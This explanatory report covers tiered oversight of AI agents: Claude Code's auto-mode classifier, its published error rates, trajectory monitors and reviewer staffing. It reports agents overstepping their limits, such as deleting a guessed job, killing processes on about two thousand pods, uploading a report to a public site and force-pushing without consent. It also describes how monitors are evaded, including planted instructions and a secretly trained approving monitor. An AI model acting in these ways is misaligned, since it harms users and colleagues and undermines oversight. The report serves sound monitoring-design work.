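# Tiered escalation from fast automated monitors to slower human reviewers

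## What tiered oversight is and why it is used

Tiered oversight is a way of supervising AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. An automated check, called the fast monitor, judges each action in seconds or less. It lets most actions through and escalates a small share, passing them to a human reviewer who can approve, stop or undo them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI practice, describes much the same arrangement as "real-time failure detection", in which automated systems track an agent's actions as they happen, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or escalate to a human.

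Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typed "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. Nobody had told the agent which job to delete, and the one it picked could have belonged to a colleague.

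Looking up the jobs changes nothing, so a fast monitor can allow that step at once. The deletion is riskier, and the monitor can block it and return the refusal to the agent, which may then find a safer route, such as asking the user for the job's number. Or the monitor can escalate, which puts the deletion on hold until a human reviewer sees the proposed command and decides. The reviewer approves the deletion if the job belongs to the user and stops it if the job is somebody else's.

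When Claude Code's monitor flags an action, it usually blocks the action and returns the refusal to the agent. Claude Code alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the monitor can flag many actions that no person reviews. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can also write rules that send chosen kinds of action straight to a person before the monitor checks them. A more cautious design could escalate every flagged action.

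### Number and speed

The older way to supervise an agent is to ask a person before each action. Claude Code originally did this by default, with a prompt before each command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that the prompts left developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and reports that users approved 97% of the prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve most of them too.

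Anthropic nonetheless reads the figure as a sign that many people click by reflex. The company was arguing for its own product, but its data on settings also suggest that many people who are required to review everything eventually review nothing. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

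Oversight gets harder as agents are added. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats human attention as the scarce resource, since one person may be able to follow one agent in detail but not hundreds. Agents that only read and summarise give a reviewer little to approve, but more of what agents do now has consequences. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or execute financial transactions, made up 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

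Speed is a separate difficulty. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early paper on governing these systems, raised the concern that an agent with no human in the loop could take several consequential actions in quick succession. Anthropic describes a later case from inside the company. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a cluster runs software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran, whereas someone reading the log the next morning would have been too late to stop them. Srikumar and Nguyen recount that when an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026, two hours passed before anyone caught it.

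An organisation can handle some of the volume by hiring more reviewers, but this does much less to speed up each review, because a reviewer still needs time to read the case.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lists what gets through when nobody checks an agent's actions: work that drifts beyond the task, occasional deletion of production resources, and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file and the agent obeys them. The post also notes that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

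Some engineers would confine the agent so that it cannot do much harm, instead of monitoring it. One way is to run it in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to anything valuable. Anthropic accepts that sandboxes are safe but finds them laborious, since somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Srikumar and Nguyen object that confinement works only against failures that the designers predicted. Both points seem right, and the two methods can be used together, since the monitor does not have to catch anything the sandbox makes impossible.

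Tiered oversight is meant to give every action a quick automated check and reserve human review for cases where a person's judgement is worth the wait. Foster describes how an escalation rule has to balance the burden of interrupting someone against the risk of letting the agent go ahead. Only a small share of cases can go to people, because a reviewer can judge only so many properly in a day, and that share has to include the cases that most need human judgement. Anthropic recommends automated checks for most work but advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

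### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in deciding whether an automated system takes an action. With a human in the loop, the action proceeds only if a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the action proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the action proceeds without a person taking part in the decision.

Writers often attach these labels to whole systems. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, classes an application as human-in-the-loop if it cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation, and as human-on-the-loop if it can complete, or very nearly complete, tasks without human intervention under normal conditions. These labels fit a tiered design poorly because the person's position changes from one action to the next. When the agent looked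 up the jobs on the cluster, the user was out of the loop. If the monitor had put the deletion on hold, the user would have been in the loop for that one step. The claim that a system has a human in the loop may therefore be true of only a few actions in a thousand, so it means little until someone says which actions it covers.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars to organisations' information systems. At level 2, the system recommends actions from a fixed catalogue and a human decides whether to execute them. At level 3, the system executes actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision and escalates anything outside its domain. Level 3 also requires the organisation to have enough staff to handle the flow of escalations, which is easy to leave out of a design document because the software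 runs just as well without it.

### Consent and veto

The exact difference between being in the loop and on the loop comes from work on undersea robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation, from full human control to a computer that acts while ignoring the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000. The difference lies between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

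At both level 5 and level 6, a person can see the proposed action beforehand and prevent it. The outcome differs only when nobody answers in time. If the agent proposes to delete the colleague's job while the reviewer is at lunch, the job is still running at level 5 when the reviewer returns, but at level 6 the agent has deleted it. What a system does when no human answers in time is its default on silence, and this default separates consent (level 5) from veto (level 6). The time in which a human can still stop the action is the veto window, and how long it needs to be depends on people as much as on software.

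An inattentive or overworked reviewer causes different problems depending on whether agents need consent to act or can act unless vetoed. If they need consent, unanswered cases pile up and agents stand idle, which people notice and complain about. If reviewers only have a veto, the agents keep working and the actions nobody read take effect. From outside, a veto system whose reviewers have stopped reading can look exactly like one whose reviewers read everything and found nothing wrong.

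Claude Code has a default for when no human can respond. When it runs without a user interface, it has no one to ask, so it terminates the process at the point where it would otherwise ask the user. Anthropic chose to keep this safeguard even though doing so loses the work.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by separating four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman objects to the scale's single line from human control to computer control, on which more of one must mean less of the other. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. Tiered oversight has a similar aim, with software handling most actions and a person controlling the ones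 that matter. The scale is still the clearest account of what happens to a single escalated action, but it describes a whole system poorly when that system holds one action for consent and runs the next without telling anyone.

### Before and after the action

At level 7 on the same scale, the computer acts and then necessarily informs the human. From this level up, a person can no longer stop an action before it happens, as they can up to level 6, and can only respond afterward.

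Screening an action before it happens can prevent harm, but it makes the agent wait, and the monitor can only predict the action's effects. Review afterward does not delay the agent and lets the reviewer see what happened, but it protects people only to the extent that someone can reverse the effects.

Claude Code uses both screening before an action and review afterward. The agent can edit files inside the user's project without a check by the AI model that monitors it, because version control, which records every change to the code, lets the user inspect and reverse the edits later. The monitor screens shell commands and requests to outside services before they run, unless the user has already allowed them by a narrow rule. In one incident that Anthropic reports, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The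 monitor blocked that step. Later review would not have been enough, because the company could have taken the report down but could not have deleted copies that other people had already made.

Foster points out that a conventional spending limit stops a program only after it exceeds the limit, when the money may already be gone. He argues for enforcement that intervenes earlier, and for requiring a stronger justification before an agent does anything irreversible. Most organisations will want both screening before an action and review afterwards. Later review can also find dangerous actions that the monitor allowed.

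### Measuring errors

An action counts as dangerous here if it would do real harm that the responsible person has not agreed to. You often can't tell this from the wording of the command alone. Deleting a job is fine if the job is yours. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is private and belongs to your team, but it is a leak if the repository is public.

Four rates describe how well a monitor performs. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 4 dangerous and 96 harmless. The monitor flags 15 of them, 3 dangerous and 12 harmless.

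| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all actions that are dangerous | 4 of 100, or 4% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless actions that the monitor flags | 12 of 96, or 12.5% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | Share of dangerous actions that the monitor lets through | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Precision | Share of flagged actions that are in fact dangerous | 3 of 15, or 20% |

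The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. This monitor flags only one in eight harmless actions, yet four out of five of its flags are false alarms. This happens because the base rate of dangerous actions is so low that even a modest error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

The escalation rate is the share of screened actions that reach a human reviewer. If the monitor screens 100 actions and sends all 15 that it flags to a person, the escalation rate is 15%. If the reviewer receives 3 of the 4 dangerous actions and approves one of them, the reviewer's miss rate is one third. Two of the 4 dangerous actions have then gone ahead, one missed by the monitor and one by the reviewer.

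### An organisation with 100,000 actions a day

From here on, this report uses a larger example. An organisation's agents take 100,000 screened actions a day, of which 20 are dangerous, so the base rate of dangerous actions is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. On average, the agents take more than one action every second.

The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. No real organisation would know that exactly 20 actions were dangerous, because it would have to catch every one to count them. The 20 might include a deletion of the wrong job, an engineer's access token uploaded to a machine where it doesn't belong, or a migration run against the live database by mistake. Anthropic has recorded attempts of each kind. The other 99,980 actions include many deletions, uploads and migrations that somebody wanted.

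## How a fast monitor decides what to allow, block or escalate

When agents take more than one action every second and only one action in 5,000 is dangerous, a fast monitor has to use very little computation on most actions and reserve more for the doubtful ones. Claude Code's auto mode, the setting in which an automated check replaces permission prompts, works this way. It is a good detailed example because Anthropic has published the order of the checks, their error rates and the reasons for several design choices.

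### Fixed rules first

Claude Code first applies fixed rules. It immediately allows actions on a built-in list of safe tools that change nothing, such as reading a file or searching for a word. It also allows edits to files inside the project, except for a set of protected files, which still need a check. Users can add rules that always allow a particular command.

Rules that users write for convenience can let dangerous commands bypass the check. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because they would let the commands most able to do damage skip the check. It keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests.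 According to Anthropic, even a narrow rule can allow a destructive command if its author did not foresee some option or file path. An organisation can prevent this by sending every shell command to the next stage, though this slightly delays each command.

### A quick verdict, then a slower one

Actions that the rules do not settle go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. These include most shell commands and web requests, changes to files outside the project, and tasks that the agent hands to another agent. The classifier first answers yes or no in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model can output. Anthropic instructs it to lean towards blocking at this stage. If it does not flag the action, the action runs.

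If it does, the model runs a second time on the same material, with an instruction to reason through the case before answering. Only that final instruction differs, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first pass.

Both stages apply the same policy, written in ordinary prose that an organisation can edit. The classifier must block some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, whatever the user has said. It must also block a longer list of risky actions unless a listed exception applies or the user has explicitly requested the action. Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code. A user authorises one by asking Claude to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

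By default, the classifier trusts only the agent's working folder and the online repositories already linked to it, so a push to another of the company's repositories looks like a leak until someone lists that repository as trusted. Many false alarms come from missing information like this, and a more capable model would not eliminate them.

### What happens after a block

When the second stage upholds the flag, the agent receives a refusal that gives the reason and tells it not to try to get around the block. A false alarm usually means the agent has to retry once, so Anthropic can tolerate some. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions from mid-May 2026 included at least one block.

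After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission, and automatic checking resumes once the user approves the pending action. The classifier has no verdict that means "ask a person". Escalation depends on the number of blocks, regardless of how serious an action is or how uncertain the classifier was about it. An agent that is blocked once from doing something serious and then finds another route will not trigger an escalation. According to Anthropic, the user gets a notification and can review a list of recent blocks, but the work continues whether or not anyone looks. An organisation that wants a person to approve every production deployment has to write that rule itself.

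In March 2026, unattended runs ended when they reached the limit on blocks. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. This saves the work but also gives an agent that has been blocked repeatedly more attempts with nobody watching.

The classifier sometimes fails to produce a verdict at all, for example because its server times out. Claude Code then blocks the action.

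### The published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In the overeager actions, the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had agreed to.

| | False-positive rate, real traffic (n = 10,000) | Miss rate, real overeager actions (n = 52) | Miss rate, artificial leaks (n = 1,000) |
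|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged. It can clear flags but not add them, so it can reduce false alarms but can only add to the misses. Both effects can be roughly estimated from the table. False alarms fall from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, so the second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms it receives. The first stage flags 93.4% of the overeager actions and the full pipeline blocks 83%, so the second stage also clears about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught.

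Suppose the organisation with 100,000 actions a day had traffic like Anthropic's. The first stage alone would flag about 8,500 harmless actions a day, while the full pipeline would block about 400. Of the 20 dangerous actions, the first stage alone would miss an average of 1.3 and the full pipeline 3.4. Very few developers would accept 8,500 interruptions a day to catch two more dangerous actions, but the organisation would regret not accepting them if those two actions deleted a live database.

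The 17% comes from about nine missed actions in a sample of 52, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the sample from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so it leaves out dangerous actions that everyone took for harmless. Those may well be the ones a classifier misses most. The figures are also for a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

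Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number". It considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. Careful reviewers seem to be rare. In a later company study of 1,053 paid testers, the classifier caught far more planted commands than the testers did.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external testing with much worse results, in which the miss rate reached 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. A miss rate depends heavily on which dangerous actions the testers choose, so the 81% and 17% figures can both be accurate, but 17% should not be treated as a fixed property of the monitor. A better model would not help with the actions outside the classifier's scope, because they never reach it.

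### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the classifier took this as consent to a force-push that the user never mentioned. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as covering a similar action later in the session.

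The second stage adds misses because a model with time to reason can find an innocent explanation for an odd-looking command. For most flagged commands that explanation is true, but the model sometimes mistakes a remark in the conversation for permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

The company's later documentation sets a stricter test. A user's message has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. Each approval normally covers only one action. This is a better standard for consent, but the documentation gives no miss rate for it, and the model still has to apply it to loosely worded messages.

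Users can also withdraw permission in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. However, the classifier works from the current transcript each time, so the ban is lost if Claude Code drops that message when it shortens a long conversation. A fixed rule in the settings avoids this.

In *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction for the call was in the user's own message. Anthropic mostly intends this, since the monitor is there to hold the agent to what the user asked for. But it also means auto mode offers much less protection against a user who asks for the wrong thing.

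### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier and proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent that mistakenly believes a job belongs to the user, for example, will probably write a persuasive explanation saying so. The classifier also doesn't receive tool results, which keeps it from following instructions that an attacker could plant in web pages and files.

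Anthropic also tested giving the classifier the agent's text and the tool results. This made it worse on overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to judge and the agent's account influences the verdict. Giving the classifier only the actions, without even the user's messages, produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The "cancel my job" case shows the drawback of this choice. The classifier receives the lookup command and the deletion command, but not the list of jobs that the lookup returned, so it cannot check whether the agent copied the job's number from the list or made it up. It can block the deletion because the user never named that job, which is the right outcome here, but it would have to block for the same reason even if the job did belong to the user.

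A more serious problem arises when the text of a command does not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears out old build files and then rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what it deletes, so in one project the command removes only files that the build can recreate, while in another the identical command removes the source code and its entire history.

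Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. They then replaced auto mode's classifier with a system that first ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gave a judging model a short report of what had changed. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the system wrongly blocked 2% of the safe versions.

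These tests ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so 62.7% is not the harm rate of Anthropic's product. The tasks also concentrated on hidden harm, which may be uncommon in ordinary work. The comparison between the two methods is more convincing because both used the same judging model. In a further test, the model had to predict a command's effects from the command and the files it used. Harm was low, at 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it was given the observed effects, it blocked only 1% of them. The model was apparently cautious because it could not know the effects, and more reasoning did not make it less so.

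Trial runs of this kind add only about half a second to each command the system allows. They suit commands whose effects stay on one machine. Restoring a copy of the workspace can't undo a message sent to an outside service, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network during the trial run and recorded any attempt to connect.

Anthropic has since given its classifier more information. When a command could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code first checks whether any exist and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. Because these facts come from Claude Code's own checks, they supply some of the missing context without exposing the classifier to whatever text the agent has read.

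It is harder to tell from the published tests whether withholding tool results protects against planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But even with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded. Nearly all the resistance came from the agents themselves, so the tests barely measure the classifier's contribution.

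### Apollo's retest and the wider rollout

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for safety, spent two weeks in 2026 looking for weaknesses in auto mode. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment, and Apollo retested it. According to Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

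Those two figures combine attacks that Anthropic had seen with attacks that Apollo had withheld. The withheld attacks are better evidence because Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them. Among these, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught, so the improvement seems real. Comparing the 7% with the earlier 17% does not show that misses more than halved, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the 17% came from agents that were trying to help.

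Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the difficulties but gives no miss rates. One difficulty is deciding what should count as user authorisation when a task runs for hours or days. Asking for consent at every turn would bring back the interruptions, but consent given on Monday morning may not cover what the agent proposes on Tuesday night.

Far more people now use this classifier than when Anthropic measured the 17%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. In September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Enterprise customers still started with manual approval. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default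 in most Claude apps on individual and Team plans the following week. By late November it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, except for organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law, which still started in manual.

In March, users had to turn on auto mode themselves. Many now have it on by default, and a good share of them will never configure which repositories and servers the classifier should trust. The documentation still says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

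### Single actions and whole trajectories

Before each action, Claude Code's classifier decides whether that one action may run, with the earlier commands as context. When one agent hands work to another, the classifier also reviews the second agent's full history of actions when that agent finishes.

Some harm arises only from a combination of actions. Suppose an agent deletes old backups to free up disk space and an hour later runs a change to the database, both at the user's request. Either action would be fine by itself, but together they leave the organisation with no way to recover if the change goes wrong. A monitor can judge the agent's whole sequence of actions in a task, called its trajectory.

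OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and paused that access after the model took actions that its users had not wanted and earlier safety tests had not predicted. The company concluded that checks on single actions could not track what such a model was working towards, so it added a monitor that reviews the model's trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is crossing a limit set by the user or the safety system. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

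Auto mode usually returns a block to the agent, which then continues working. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session, it interrupts a person, and the rest of the task waits for that person's decision. This seems right for the problems it looks for, because if the whole task is heading in the wrong direction, the agent may respond to one refused step by finding another. But a false alarm is much more disruptive. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

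A trajectory monitor may also notice a problem late, when the early steps have already taken effect and a pause can prevent only the remaining ones. Apollo Research raises the related question of whether monitors that block single actions should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops a good deal of harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to step in. Longer records also take more time and money to process and can contain planted instructions, and models tend to judge them less well.

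The public evidence for OpenAI's monitor is thin. The company replayed a small number of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no rates or false-alarm figures. In one of those misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine. The command timed out and never ran. It might have been rated differently if it had run, so the low rating reflects luck more than the monitor's performance.

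An organisation could run both kinds of monitor. Only a check on each action can stop a single irreversible command before it runs, and a check on the trajectory can catch the deleted backups. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparison of the two on the same tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much trajectory checks add to checks on each action.

### What it means to trust a monitor

People often call a monitor "trusted" when they rely on it to check an agent they trust less. They may mean that the monitor has no aims against the overseer, that it is competent at this task, or that its errors are independent of the agent's. A monitor can have any one of these qualities without the others.

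Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier that sorts text by a fixed list of safety categories. On the tasks with hidden harm, it blocked no commands, dangerous or safe. There is no reason to suspect it of sabotage, but it was not competent at these tasks. It may still be good at the work it was designed for.

A monitor can make errors that are independent of the agent's and still be ineffective. For example, one that blocked 10% of commands at random would let through 90% of the dangerous ones.

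A monitor that is competent but not independent of the model it checks is harder to spot. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses its own conversation for misuse right after writing a reply. On one model, it identified 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That is useful for a cheap check. But if Claude helps with a harmful request because it misunderstood the request, it may well misunderstand it again when assessing the conversation. Anthropic uses the system only to flag conversations for further investigation and keeps separate safeguards for blocking.

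Claude Code can end up in a similar position. If the usual classifier model is unavailable, it generally falls back on the model running the session. The only exception in Anthropic's documentation is for sessions on its Fable models. The same model then both proposes and judges the action. Withholding the agent's explanations still helps, because the judging copy at least does not start from the agent's account of what it is doing.

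A monitor could also be skilled and independent and still have the wrong aims. For example, somebody could secretly train a capable model from another company to approve every transfer to one particular account. Its ordinary mistakes would differ from the agent's, and it would do well on a test of dangerous commands unless the test included a transfer to that account. A low miss rate is therefore evidence of competence on the tested cases, but very weak evidence about the monitor's aims.

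Independence between the monitor's errors and the agent's matters most in practice for the errors that Anthropic has documented. A monitor is needed only when the agent has already gone wrong, so it should be judged by its miss rate on the dangerous actions that this agent proposes. A monitor that misses 10% of dangerous actions in a general test will also miss about 10% of the agent's mistakes if its errors are independent of the agent's. But if it misreads vague requests in the same way as the agent, it may miss most of the mistakes those requests cause, and the general test will not have revealed this.

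Auto mode's published misses look partly like errors that the agent and the classifier share. For example, the agent took "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, and the classifier made the same mistake from the same sentence. The miss rates also fit this reading, at 5.7% for artificial leaks and 17% for the 52 overeager actions that a Claude agent really attempted. But leaks may be easier to recognise, and 52 is a small sample, so the gap isn't proof by itself. A good test would be to run another company's classifier on the same overeager actions and count how many of the nine misses it repeated.

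## How many cases can reach a person

Auto mode returns most of its flags to the agent, so after a false alarm the agent usually retries without taking up anyone's time. Suppose instead that the organisation with 100,000 actions a day held every flagged action for a human reviewer. The number of reviewers it would need depends on how many actions the agents take, the base rate, and the monitor's error rates.

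### A day's escalations

Reviewers receive the dangerous actions that the monitor catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

cases per day = N × [b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f]

Here N is the number of actions per day, b is the base rate, m is the monitor's miss rate and f is its false-positive rate.

As an illustration, the table uses the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode. It compares sending people everything the full pipeline flags, at a miss rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, with sending them everything the first stage flags. Each review is assumed to take five minutes.

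| | Full pipeline | First stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 400 | 8,498 |
| Dangerous actions flagged | 16.6 | 18.7 |
| Cases for reviewers | 417 | 8,517 |
| Precision | 4% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer-hours | 35 | 710 |
| Dangerous actions that pass | 3.4 | 1.3 |

With the full pipeline, reviewers spend about two hours for each dangerous action they receive. Using only the first stage adds 675 hours of review a day and sends them two more dangerous actions, or about 325 hours for each additional one.

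The extra cases are a poor use of reviewers' time because they are hardly more dangerous than the average action. Among the actions that the first stage flags and the second stage clears, about one in 3,900 is dangerous, compared with one in 5,000 among all actions. The one-in-3,900 estimate is rough because it depends on about five of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to justify the work.

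Five minutes per case is a guess, and the total scales with it. The full pipeline's 35 hours would fall to seven at one minute per case and rise to 104 at fifteen. A reviewer can probably judge the deletion of a cluster job in a minute if the request includes the job owner's name, but a database migration could take much longer.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review of how to evaluate and run these systems, advises teams to choose a monitor's settings and then work out how many cases those settings will send to people. Jarmak argues that a percentage does not define an operating policy until someone converts it into this expected number of cases. Even a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions.

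### Why most flags are false alarms

Precision follows from the same four quantities by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that an action is dangerous once the monitor has flagged it:

precision = b × (1 − m) ÷ [b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f]

For the full pipeline, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous is 0.000166 ÷ (0.000166 + 0.003999), or about 4%. The share is this low because harmless actions are 5,000 times as common as dangerous ones, while the monitor is only about 200 times as likely to flag a dangerous action as a harmless one.

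Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that watches computer systems for intruders. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rarely the thing it tests for occurs. Axelsson's example is a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

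His computer installation is about the size of the example here, with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. It has one security officer, who probably has other duties. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of the alarms are real.

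Catching more dangerous actions would raise precision only slightly. If the full pipeline missed nothing, its precision would rise from 4% to 4.8%, whereas halving its false-positive rate would nearly double it. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 6,000, compared with one in 250 now.

Axelsson worried more that the officer would learn to ignore the alarms, even when there was time to investigate them all. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and other industrial plants. These suggested that most operators would already distrust a device if half its alarms were false. Anthropic's more recent study of paid testers also found that they blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

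Review can be worthwhile even when precision is low. Stopping the deletion of a live database is well worth two hours of work, and an organisation might gladly do that work 16 times a day. But a reviewer who finds 24 harmless cases for every dangerous one has to stay alert through all of them.

Safer agents would make that harder. If the agents improved until only two actions a day were dangerous, the monitor would still flag about 402 cases, and reviewers would work almost as long as before. Precision would fall to 0.4%, or about one dangerous case in every few hundred reviewed. The organisation would be much safer, but someone would eventually question whether the reviewers were worth paying for. To save reviewers' time, the organisation has to reduce false alarms or stop sending some of them to people.

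Because harmful actions are rare, the share of allowed actions that are harmless is also a misleading measure of how well a monitor works. In the example, that share is 99.997%, but it would be 99.98% with no monitor.

### How long a case waits

Thirty-five hours of review a day would keep about one and a half people busy around the clock. An organisation that scheduled exactly that much reviewing time would still have long queues, because cases arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot work ahead during quiet hours.

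The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in order. Cases arrive at random, and some reviews take longer than others. If the reviewer can handle more cases an hour than arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision is:

mean time = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

A reviewer who takes five minutes on average can handle 12 cases an hour. If 10 arrive each hour, the mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes, including an average of five minutes for the review. If 11.5 arrive each hour, an increase of 15%, the mean time quadruples to two hours. If 12 or more arrive each hour, the backlog grows for as long as that continues.

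Part of the delay comes from variation in how long reviews take. At 10 arrivals an hour, the wait before a review would halve from 25 minutes to 12.5 if every review took exactly five minutes. Organisations could get some of this benefit by sending unusually long cases to a separate person, so that one difficult migration doesn't hold up a dozen simple deletions.

In the running example, about 17 cases arrive each hour if the agents work evenly through the day and night. Two reviewers on duty at all times could handle 24 an hour. The mean time is about 10 minutes if they share one queue and about 18 minutes if each has a separate queue, because one reviewer can then be idle while cases wait for the other.

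Even this comfortable arrangement is sensitive to the monitor's false-positive rate. In the table, the miss rate stays at 17% and the two reviewers still share a queue.

| False-positive rate | Cases a day | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 317 | 7 minutes |
| 0.4% | 417 | 10 minutes |
| 0.5% | 517 | 26 minutes |
| 0.6% | 616 | No stable average: the backlog grows by about 40 cases a day |

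Anthropic measured its 0.4% rate on 10,000 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29% to 0.54%. Two reviewers would answer in about seven minutes at the lower end and in over an hour at the upper end. An organisation therefore can't plan its staffing from a published rate, even if its traffic is just like Anthropic's, and has to count its own flags for a few weeks first.

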